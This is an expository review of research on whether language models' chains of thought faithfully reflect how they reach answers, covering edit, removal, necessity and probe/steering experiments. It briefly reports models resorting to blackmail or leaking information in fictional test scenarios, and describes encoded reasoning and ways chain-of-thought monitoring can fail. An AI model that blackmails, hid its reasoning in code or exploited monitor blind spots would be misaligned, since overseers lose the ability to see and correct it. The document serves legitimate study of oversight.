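The effect of model size depended on the task. For the Qwen 3 models, the table gives agreement before the edit, then agreement both before and after it.

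| Parameters | RiceChem | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.44, 0.17 | 0.26, 0.13 |
| 4 billion | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.48, 0.16 |
| 8 billion | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.30 |
| 14 billion | 0.82, 0.67 | 0.54, 0.22 |
| 32 billion | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.66, 0.24 |
| 235 billion | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.16 |

On CRUXEval, the largest model agreed with its own traces most often, but its score fell from 0.74 to 0.16 when it also had to follow an edited trace. A reader who judged the trustworthiness of traces by agreement would therefore have chosen the model least likely to keep following its traces after they were edited.

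Somov and colleagues suggest that a strong code model can work out the output from the function itself. A rubric is harder to bypass, because the grade is defined as a count of its items. This explanation is plausible and fits models B and C, but F_Strong does not show what the models answered instead, since a model that keeps its original answer and one that makes an arithmetic error both score zero.

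#### Reading the scores on two-answer tasks

AVeriTeC and TabFact have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed after the edit would match the edited chain half the time. The averages of 0.55 and 0.48 are therefore much weaker evidence of chain use than the similar figure on RiceChem.

The scores also count unreadable outputs as failures. Qwen3-235B scored 0.12 after edits on AVeriTeC, and under one set of instructions its ordinary accuracy on that dataset was 0.00. Bad reasoning alone would rarely get every answer wrong when there are only two choices. More likely, the model often wrote outputs that the researchers' pattern-matching program could not match to either verdict.

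Another problem with AVeriTeC is that the prompt tells the model to base its verdict on the checklist but never explains how to combine the yes-or-no answers into a verdict. The model has to infer the rule from the worked examples, so some failures may come from inferring the wrong rule.

#### Why corrections worked less well

Models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing a chain can disrupt a good answer more reliably than it can repair a bad one.

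But the two kinds of edit also use different problems. Corrections apply only where the model got the chain wrong, and these problems are probably harder. Pan and Pan show how much this sort of selection can matter. Let A be 1 if the model responds to an edit correctly, and C be 1 if it got the original problem right. Then the difference between the score on correctly answered problems and the score on all problems is

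E[A | C = 1] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems. It responds correctly to edits on 640 of those and on 80 of the other 200. It scores 80% on the problems it solved and 72% overall, a difference of eight points. On arithmetic problems, Pan and Pan measured a difference of 7.4 points for the model GLM-5.3, and the number of operations in each problem accounted for about 43% of it. The contrast between corrections and counterfactual edits may partly have the same source.

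### Telling or training a model to follow its chain

Because the standard prompt doesn't mention that someone might edit the chain, Somov and colleagues tried a second version. In it, they told the model that the chain may have been altered and takes priority over the original context. In a third version, they called the chain "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", to be followed even against common sense.

The effects varied widely across models and datasets. For Qwen-3 8B, the strongest instructions raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. For Llama-3.1 8B, they lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on RiceChem and raised it from 0.26 to 0.35 on AVeriTeC.

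Somov and colleagues conclude that prompting gives limited and inconsistent gains, but their full results include some larger ones. On AVeriTeC, the strongest instructions raised Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B stayed at about 0.15 with every prompt.

The researchers also trained two models to follow edited chains, using *direct preference optimisation*. Each training example pairs a response that follows the edited chain, y₊, with a "stubborn" response that keeps the original answer, y₋. Training minimises the average of

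−log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] ),

where x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, β is a constant (here 0.1), and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the response that follows the edit becomes more likely, compared with the stubborn one, than it was at the start.

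Each cell below gives agreement before the edit, then agreement both before and after.

| Dataset | Qwen-3 8B, original | Qwen-3 8B, trained | Llama-3.1 8B, original | Llama-3.1 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.86, 0.73 | 0.35, 0.27 | 0.31, 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.72, 0.31 | 0.93, 0.29 | 0.51, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.26 | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.22, 0.18 |
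| CRUXEval | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.37 | 0.32, 0.22 | 0.41, 0.34 |

F_Strong rose in seven of the eight comparisons, which Somov and colleagues take as evidence that preference training works much better than prompting. But some of that rise came from more agreement before the edit. On RiceChem, Qwen's F_Strong rose by 21 points, while the share of its agreements that remained after the edit rose only from 83% to 85%.

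Qwen's result on AVeriTeC is the study's clearest example of agreement rising without greater use of the chain. Training raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and agreement from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong went from 0.31 to 0.29, a difference too small to mean much with 178 claims. The share of agreements that survived an edit fell from 43% to 31%. The model had become better at writing checklists and verdicts that matched, but no better at changing the verdict when the checklist changed, a failure that agreement alone would not have revealed.

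### What the front-door criterion assumes

Somov and colleagues describe their protocol as an application of Pearl's *front-door criterion*, a method for estimating the effect of X on Y when something unmeasured may influence both. It uses an intermediate variable M that meets three conditions. X must affect Y only through M, nothing unmeasured may influence both X and M, and X must account for anything else that links M with Y. The effect is then

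P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

In the edit test, X is the question, M is the chain and Y is the answer. Model B has a direct route from question to answer, which violates the first condition. Assuming that condition therefore rules out the possibility that the test is meant to investigate.

*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing software agents built on language models, avoids this by writing the answer as a function of both the question and the chain,

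a = f_a(q, T(q); θ),

where T(q) is the chain the model writes for question q and θ stands for its weights. Under this description, the direct route may or may not be in use, and editing T while holding q fixed can help to find out.

The front-door formula also estimates how the question affects the answer, which researchers can find out by changing the question and running the model again. But they want to know how the chain affects the answer while the question stays the same, and an edit measures that directly. The results of Somov and colleagues contradict the criterion's first condition in cases where a model keeps its original answer because it is still working from the question.

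### Reasoning models that can argue back

The models in *Breaking the Chain* had to answer immediately after the edit. Current *reasoning models* are trained to write long chains in which they often check and revise their work. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics, law and logic puzzles from PrOntoQA. For each problem, OpenAI's model o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument that led to a specific wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's chain and let the model continue.

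Their definition of faithfulness combines three conditions:

RF = 1[χ(o) = 1 and χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1],

where o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the insertion. The consistency measure χ is 1 if each part of the output supports the same conclusion as the part before it, or openly explains why it departs from it. The influence measure κ is 1 if the insertion changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. The researchers counted only cases where the inserted argument opposed the model's original conclusion.

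By this definition, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest faithfulness score, 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the lowest, 26.1%. Among the OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b (27.5% against 32.1%). Average scores were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%).

Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, and fewer from a lack of influence. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics and code to *silent corrections*, where a model drops the flawed argument without saying what was wrong with it. A silent correction misleads the reader, but the model may still have used its chain, by writing a sound argument after the flawed one and taking its answer from that. So the 49.7% doesn't estimate how often models ignore their reasoning.

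A model that points out the flaw and returns to its original conclusion satisfies the consistency condition, and many readers would consider this the best possible response. As the formula is written, though, the model would still fail, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

The comparison of training methods is still useful despite this, because it applies one definition throughout. MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 59.3% before training on worked examples and 60.1% after. Adding reinforcement learning then lowered the score to 46.3%. In the Olmo 3 family, the same final step lowered it from 61.4% to 50.9%. A version of MiMo trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7%, barely below the original model, so the large drops came only where reinforcement learning followed training on worked examples. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for format and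 correct answers do nothing to encourage consistent reasoning.

### What a failed edit test can mean

#### The model may be right to reject the edit

One of the CRUXEval examples is a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the trace records y = 4 and the output is 8. The edit changes the trace to y = 7, which implies an output of 14. But the model still has the function and the input, which show that y is 4, so a careful programmer in its position would answer 8.

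The essay *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) argues that people read far too much into the evidence against chains of thought, and they can make the same mistake with a failed edit test. A model might use its chain unless it detects an error, and only then go back to the question. Such a model would fail many edit tests even though its answers came from its chains when the chains were left unedited.

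Whether this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. A teacher who corrects a rubric by hand expects the grade to change, and a model that overrides the correction is at fault whatever its reasons. But if the test is meant to show how the model reached its original answer, a model that sensibly refuses to follow an edit may or may not have used the original chain.

A model may refuse to follow an edited chain because it has good reason to distrust it. A corrected chain gives no such reason, since it agrees with the question, yet models followed corrections less often than planted errors. The corrections fell on harder problems, so this points to trouble deriving the answer from the chain as much as to a tendency to keep the original answer. Explicit instructions to trust the chain greatly improved the results of two of the larger models on AVeriTeC, which suggests that some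 of their earlier refusals were caution. The same instructions made no difference to Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, so the kind of caution that instructions can remove does not explain its refusals there.

#### The model may be unable to apply the map

A model might try to follow the edited chain but miscount the rubric or run the query incorrectly. The fact that its answer agreed with its chain before the edit doesn't rule this out. Model B's answer agrees with its chain every time without Model B applying the map, so it could be very bad at applying it.

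For rubrics, a simple control would be to show the model the edited rubric without the student's answer and ask for the score. If the model counts correctly there but not when the student's answer is present, the student's answer is interfering. This control doesn't work as cleanly for TabFact and CRUXEval, because a query needs the table and a trace needs the function's last line, so the model has to consult the question even to follow the chain. When Somov and colleagues had an outside program apply the map, most of the gap disappeared.

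It also helps to record which wrong answer the model gives, not only whether it succeeds or fails. After the edit to y = 7, an answer of 8 suggests that the model worked from the function, while 15 suggests that it tried to double 7 but made an arithmetic error.

#### The edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write

An edited chain may be unlike the text a model has learned to continue, so the model might react to the chain's strangeness rather than its meaning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with reasoning models in fictional scenarios where the models sometimes resort to blackmail or leak information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the chains. These sentences were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had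 the model generate many continuations at the same point and chose one with the required meaning.

Sentences from outside the context had an average effect close to zero. The model's own continuations had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the outside sentences made no difference to the text immediately after them, compared with 11% of the model's own. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits would have greatly underestimated how much the chain mattered.

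Edits by another model do not avoid this problem. In one intervention in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a second model writes the next step in the style of the rest of the chain. The step looks natural to a reader, but Macar and colleagues found that sentences taken from other models had little more effect than handwritten ones.

How much this matters varies between datasets. Changing one rubric item from true to false gives a rubric that the model might well have written for a slightly weaker student, and models followed such edits fairly often. But a good code model would almost never write a trace in which 3 + 1 makes 7, so generating more traces for the same function would not produce a natural example. The clean data for the arithmetic task also lacked such examples. As models get better at writing correct chains, there are fewer natural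 alternatives to test them with.

### What a passed edit test can mean

Passing this test is stronger evidence that a model uses its chain than agreement between the chain and the answer. If the question is unchanged and the model consistently gives the answer implied by the edited chain, then the chain can control its answer. Models B and C would fail because they ignore the written chain.

Editing the chain creates a conflict between the question and the chain that the original run did not have. Suppose a model computes −1 directly from the question, 2 × 9 − 19, and also from the written step, 18 − 19. Either computation would be enough to produce the answer. If the model follows the written step whenever the two disagree, it will answer 31 after the step is edited to 50 − 19, and it will pass every test of this kind. In the unedited run, though, it already had the answer without the chain.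 Cox and colleagues have found models following misleading chains that they did not need.

Editing such a model's chain is still a reliable way to change its answer, which is all that the teacher with the rubric wants. Testing whether the model needed the chain requires removing it.

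## Removing or replacing the chain

A *removal test* keeps the question but removes the chain, either by making the model answer immediately or by replacing the chain with irrelevant text. Suppose a model has to answer 2 × 9 − 19 without first writing 18 − 19. If it can only guess, it probably has no complete way to compute the answer directly from the question. If it still answers −1, it can compute the answer directly, but it may not have done so when it wrote the chain. A model that computes the answer both ways but uses the result from its chain will pass every edit test and still answer correctly when the chain is removed.

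Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a chain gives a lower limit on how often it needed the chain. If a model answers 93% of questions correctly with a chain and 15% without one, it needed the chain for at least 78% of the questions, or 84% of its correct answers. It may or may not have used the chain for the other 16%.

### Measuring how much the chain matters

Those two accuracies come from Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They looked for tasks on which a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored below 20% without a chain and above 90% with one, and chose three:

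| Task | Question | Without chain (%) | With chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Alternation | How few swaps make a string of 0s and 1s alternate? (−1 if impossible) | 18 | 100 |
| Calendar Arithmetic | How many business days lie between two dates, or what date follows an offset? | 15 | 93 |
| Largest Island | How large is the biggest connected group of 1s in a grid? | 18 | 92.5 |

The models trained and tested later in the paper were versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, so these figures don't show how much Olmo needs a chain. Some of the questions are also easier than the task suggests. For example, the string 10001111001110 in the paper has eight 1s and six 0s, so it can't alternate, and a model can answer −1 just by counting.

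Liu and colleagues' measures use probabilities instead of accuracy. The model writes a chain and an answer, right or wrong, and p_orig is the probability it gives that answer after its chain. Then p_nec is the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason, and p_sub is the probability after a chain of the same length from an unrelated task. The two measures are

Necessity = (log p_orig − log p_nec) / −(log p_orig + log p_nec),

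Substantivity = (log p_orig − log p_sub) / −(log p_orig + log p_sub).

The Necessity and Substantivity scores both run from −1 to 1. A score near 0 means that the intervention hardly changed the probability, and a score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model relied on the chain (Necessity) or on its content (Substantivity).

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 with the chain and 0.90 without. The natural logarithms are −0.0101 and −0.1054, so

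Necessity = (0.1054 − 0.0101) / (0.1054 + 0.0101) ≈ 0.83.

This model would nearly always give the same answer without the chain, yet it scores 0.83 out of 1. Other cases are just as odd:

| Probability with chain | Probability without chain | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The chain in the third row raises the probability from 5% to 60% but gets a lower score than the chain in the first row, which raises it from 90% to 99%. The score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms, so as p_orig approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0, the score approaches 1 for almost any value of p_nec. Chains often end by stating the answer, which makes the model nearly certain of what to write next, so high scores should be common. A high Necessity score shows that the chain made the model more certain, but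 judging whether the model could have answered without the chain requires looking at p_nec itself.

### Is a model that was told the answer a fair test case?

Liu and colleagues checked their measures by training models with known faults, using 5,000 examples per task. For the *post-hoc* model, each prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. The *internalised* model learned to write a chain about a different task and then the right answer. The *encoded* model learned to write its reasoning in a code, which replaced the digit 3 with "tuna" in the Largest Island task.

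Liu and colleagues compared each model's scores with those of the original model, dividing the difference between the averages by the typical spread of the scores. As training went on, Necessity increasingly separated the post-hoc model from the original, and Substantivity did the same for the internalised model, as expected. But they report these results as curves and set no cutoff, so the results don't show how often the measures would catch a post-hoc model or wrongly flag a healthy one. They also had trouble keeping the internalised and encoded models accurate, which they think may explain some unexpected scores.

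The post-hoc result is weaker than it looks. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc model's chain to measure Necessity, they left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it. This is a sensible check that Necessity drops when the answer is available elsewhere, but a model that works out its own answer and then writes a chain to fit it differs from this one in several ways.

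A back-fitting model may be somewhat less sure of its answer without the chain, and a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 would give it a score of 0.83, which looks good. It may also do its private calculation while writing the chain, so removing the chain would also remove the time it had to calculate. Such a model would be hard to find on these tasks, because back-fitting is more likely on easy questions and Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a model could rarely do without a chain. The arithmetic networks that Wang and colleagues trained on unreliable chains would be closer to a back-fitting model, because they learned to work out the answer from the question themselves.

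Liu and colleagues note that in any removal test, a model that has always written a chain before answering may do badly without one because the situation is unfamiliar, even if it didn't need the chain to compute the answer.

### Tasks too long for one pass

The transformer architecture gives a more general reason to think that models use their chains on hard problems. A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer can return its result to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write some of the intermediate results in the text and read them back.

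Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this precise. They break a network into simple operations with at most two inputs each and count the operations along the longest path from one readable token to the next. Multiplying two numbers counts as 1. Adding four numbers counts as 2, because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

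4370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490. For the 27-billion-parameter version it is 11,662.

A single pass can't perform any calculation that needs a longer sequence of operations than this. But nobody knows how many of these elementary operations a model uses for a step such as "the brother of a granddaughter is a grandson", so we can't use the bound to determine whether a family puzzle with ten facts is too long for Gemma to solve in one pass. To find out, someone has to remove the chain and check whether Gemma still solves the puzzle.

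The argument also depends on the network's design. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, find that a similar measure of depth has grown slowly across open-weight models. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4. They warn that models which feed their internal states back into themselves without turning them into words could have far greater depth. Such a model could do long calculations that never appear in its chain.

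Models are getting better at answering without a chain. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can solve half of the maths problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes without a chain, and that this length has been doubling every nine months. The human times are the model's own estimates. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 99.8% of problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations without a chain, though they couldn't control how each company runs its models. Many synthetic reasoning puzzles are about this long, so a newer model may not need its chain for a puzzle that an older model needed its chain to solve.

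### What a necessary chain leaves out

If hard tasks force a model to work through its chain, reading the chain should be more informative on those tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. The result supports the argument from difficulty, but detecting that a model used a clue is easier than establishing that each written step contributed to the answer.

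Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one of their tasks, Qwen3-8B reads a patient's details and laboratory results and picks one of ten thyroid conditions. They count the chain as necessary if the model, made to answer at once, gives the correct diagnosis a probability below 0.01. A blind guess would give it 0.1, so in these cases the model's immediate answer was firmly a different diagnosis. They conclude that the model can't have settled on its diagnosis before writing the chain.

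They then removed one detail at a time from the prompt and sampled a thousand or more chains for each version. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the share without it, the detail must have influenced at least

R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. If including the patient's sex raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, for example, it mattered in at least a fifth of them. On the cases where the chain was necessary, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either as a reason.

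Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry acted while the model was writing the chain, even though the chain didn't mention it. To test whether the model instead added these details at the last moment, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the detail in question and cut them off where the model's answer stopped changing. They then put the detail back into the prompt while holding the chain and its internal activations fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

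No deterministic rule maps a reasoning chain to a diagnosis, so these chains could leave out influences on the answer and still look complete. In a dataset that has such a rule, an unstated influence could change which chain the model writes, and the answer would still follow from that chain.

### Extra computation

A model may also need the chain's tokens but not their content. Each extra token gives the network another set of activations to compute with. Suppose model D works out 2 × 9 − 19 directly from the question but needs the activations at a few more tokens to finish. It completes this calculation while writing 18 − 19, without using what it has written. Model D fails without the chain, just as model A does.

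| Model | Edit the chain to 50 − 19 | Answer with no chain | Answer after irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works from the chain | 31 | Guesses | Guesses |
| B: works from the question | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| D: works from the question, but needs extra tokens | 96 | Guesses | 96 |
| Computes both ways and trusts the chain | 31 | 96 | 96, if it ignores the irrelevant text |

Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler in 2023, but some recent models do benefit. For every question, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer, after ten worked examples in the same format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

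| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8, 57.0 | 71.8, 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0, 61.7 | 96.0, 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5, 32.7 | 70.6, 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0, 9.7 | 69.6, 69.2 |

The gains from filler are small compared with those from a real chain, and not all of them come from working on the question. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from using anything before them, including the question.

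The depth formula also implies a limit on what filler can do. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to Gemma 3 1B's longest path, so extra tokens let a model do more things at once but hardly any more in sequence. That suits multiplication, where the sixteen single-digit products don't depend on one another, but it would not help much with a long proof in which every step needs the one before. On a problem like that, model D is not a realistic worry, and the tokens of the chain have to carry information from one step to the next.

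Replacing the chain with irrelevant text can instead overstate how much the model needed the chain's content. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B lists of animals or colours as filler, its accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to nearly zero because it abandoned the answer format and wrote at length. Such a drop is weak evidence that the model needed the content of a chain.

A model can also need the chain's content without using it in the sense a reader would understand. Liu and colleagues' encoded model should fail if someone removes its chain or replaces it with an unrelated one, because the chain contains its working. But a reader who took "tuna" to mean a fish would not be following the calculation. Liu and colleagues test for this by paraphrasing the chain, as Lanham and colleagues did, which should break the code. The effect of paraphrasing was clearest early in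 training and sometimes faded later.

<!-- Note to the editor: this section tells METR's clue study only from METR's own progress report (S8). The researcher's note says the tool refused METR's page for the study as "not to be used" and said not to seek it elsewhere. S6 is a copy of that study from another site, so I did not draw on it. The study's detailed set-up and figures are therefore missing; they can go in if you confirm that S6 may be used. -->

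## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look in its activations for an answer that was already present when the model began writing its chain. Editing or removing the chain cannot show whether such an answer existed or whether it shaped the chain.

### Probes, steering and state swapping

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the activations at one token. Suppose a researcher records a model's activations just after it has read 2 × 9 − 19, does the same for thousands of other questions, and trains a probe to predict the answers. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contained enough information to give the answer before the chain began. But the question also contains enough information to give the answer, and a powerful probe could do the arithmetic itself, so the probe has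 to be simple, usually a single linear formula. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is in the activations, and the model may never use it.

*Activation steering* tests whether the model uses information represented in its activations. The researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the answer changes. The vector might, for example, point from typical "no" activations towards typical "yes" activations. A vector strong enough to change the answer may also damage the model's reasoning in general or make it write a different chain.

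*State swapping*, which researchers usually call activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose researchers replace the activations at the written 18 with those from a run where the chain contained 50 instead. If the answer changes from 96 to 31 (modulo 97), the answer depends on something the model stores at that token. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt essentially defines what the experiment tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why a swap that changes nothing is hard to interpret. The copied activations may not fit the rest of the run, the information may be spread over many activations, or the model may have several *circuits* (groups of components that together carry out a computation) that do the same job.

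### Answers that a probe can read before the chain

On many yes-or-no questions, a probe can predict a model's answer before the model has written a word of its chain. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence about a historical event contain something from the wrong period?
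- **Social Chemistry:** is an action socially acceptable?
- **Sports Understanding:** is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?
- **Logical Deduction:** does a statement follow from a few facts, such as the order of three books on a shelf?

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

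w = μ_yes − μ_no.

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activations and w, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers rated each probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

They also took 50 correct outputs for each model and task. In one test they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, and in the other they had GPT-5 make small changes to the chain so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models, except for the third column, which gives the average difference between their published accuracies with and without a chain.

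| Task | Probe AUC before the chain | Average accuracy gain from the chain (points) | Answers changed by removal (%) | Answers changed by a misleading chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 | 2 to 14 | 52 to 78 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 | 0 to 2 | 10 to 38 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 | 10 to 52 | 16 to 54 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 | 0 to 20 | 18 to 40 |

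Removing the chain changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the models usually form their answers before writing the chain. The misleading chains changed many more answers. On Anachronisms, they changed over half of every model's answers, even though chains hardly help on that task. So even if a model forms an answer early, a misleading chain can still change it.

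The probes did worst on Logical Deduction, where the chain helped most on average. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out these answers while writing the chain. This is plausible, but two of their other results fit it less well. The chain helped almost as much on Sports Understanding, where four of the five probes scored above 0.9. Within Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain and also had the strongest probe.

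Qwen 2.5 3B's probe on Logical Deduction scored only 0.69, yet removing the chain changed none of the model's 50 answers. The model could evidently answer those questions without a chain. It may have worked out the answers after the colon, or held them in a form that the probe couldn't detect. For Gemma 2 9B on Sports Understanding, the probe scored 0.96, but removing the chain changed 52% of the answers. Either the information at the colon did not determine the answer, or the ellipsis interfered with the model's answering. The model had answered 77.8% of the questions correctly when the prompt asked for only an answer.

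A probe can also score highly when the model does use its chain. One Anachronisms question has a soldier speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The probe can detect that a model registered the anachronism while reading, even if the model later takes its answer from its chain. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions back into words, they found general terms such as "impossible". They accept that the probes pick up concepts like implausibility, which imply the answer in context, rather than a stored answer of A.

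### Steering models into wrong answers

To test whether this information affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe direction to the activations at every token the model wrote:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw,

where xₜ stands for the activations at token t, in the layer with the best probe, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. They steered towards the wrong answer on questions that the model had originally got right. For comparison, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

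The probe direction changed more answers than the random vectors for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models. The random vectors still had a considerable effect, changing roughly half the answers at high strengths, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options. Strong steering also made many outputs unreadable, so most experiments stopped before covering the full range of strengths.

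Cox and colleagues then used another model, GPT-5-mini, to classify the reasoning behind the wrong answers, looking for two failures. In *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise that supports the wrong answer. One model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence in the question was plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement that limes are the cheapest to be implausible.

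Both failures occurred, but many outputs had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which Cox and colleagues call hallucination. To check the judge's consistency, they had it reclassify 200 outputs, and it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. It had originally labeled 108 of these outputs as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 5 as sound reasoning. So in this sample, fewer than a quarter of the chains had been fitted to the wrong answer in a way that made sense.

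#### Are the invented premises back-fitting?

Confabulation looks much like model C's back-fitting, and non-entailment looks like model B giving a changed answer after a correct chain. Model A should show neither failure, because it has no early answer to change.

However, the steering continued through the whole chain and into the answer, so model A could fail in both ways. A constant push towards "plausible" might lead it to write that Messi plays basketball, and it would then draw the conclusion its chain supports. The push towards "implausible" at the final token might also change the answer after a correct chain about limes. The random vectors don't rule this out, because they have no meaning that could push the text towards either answer.

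Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from steering acting directly on the answer token, and they take no position on whether steering changes an earlier decision. They suggest stopping the steering before the phrase that introduces the answer, so that it still affects the chain but no longer acts directly on the answer. An experiment to isolate a decision made before the chain would have to change activations only at the question's tokens and let the model write the rest without steering. Even that might change how the model understood the question, and it could then reason faithfully from a mistaken belief about Messi.

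Their best argument is that confabulation takes some skill. To make it plausible that Messi shot a free throw, the model has to produce a falsehood that connects him to basketball, and general damage to its reasoning would seldom lead to one. This is good evidence that the direction is meaningful. But it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer, since a model steadily steered towards "plausible" could also arrive at such a falsehood one word at a time.

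A smaller experiment suggests that these results may not extend to reasoning models. On GPT-OSS 20B, the probes performed much worse except on Anachronisms, where they still scored above 0.9, and steering had a negligible effect on every task. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models rely more on their chains, but add that their steering method may be too weak to control these models.

### Arithmetic that the model works out as it writes

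Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion from synthetic arithmetic. A typical problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. After three worked examples, the models wrote chains in a fixed format:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token and layer. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others whose sums had not appeared in training. The table gives the best accuracy any probe reached for Qwen2.5-7B.

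| Value | Before the chain (%) | During the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B, when the question states it outright (B = 2) | 100 | 100 |
| B, when it takes one sum (B = 2 + 3) | 50.5 | 100 |
| A, which takes two sums | 17.9 | 97.4 |
| C, a sum that the answer doesn't need | 43.7 | 23.7 |

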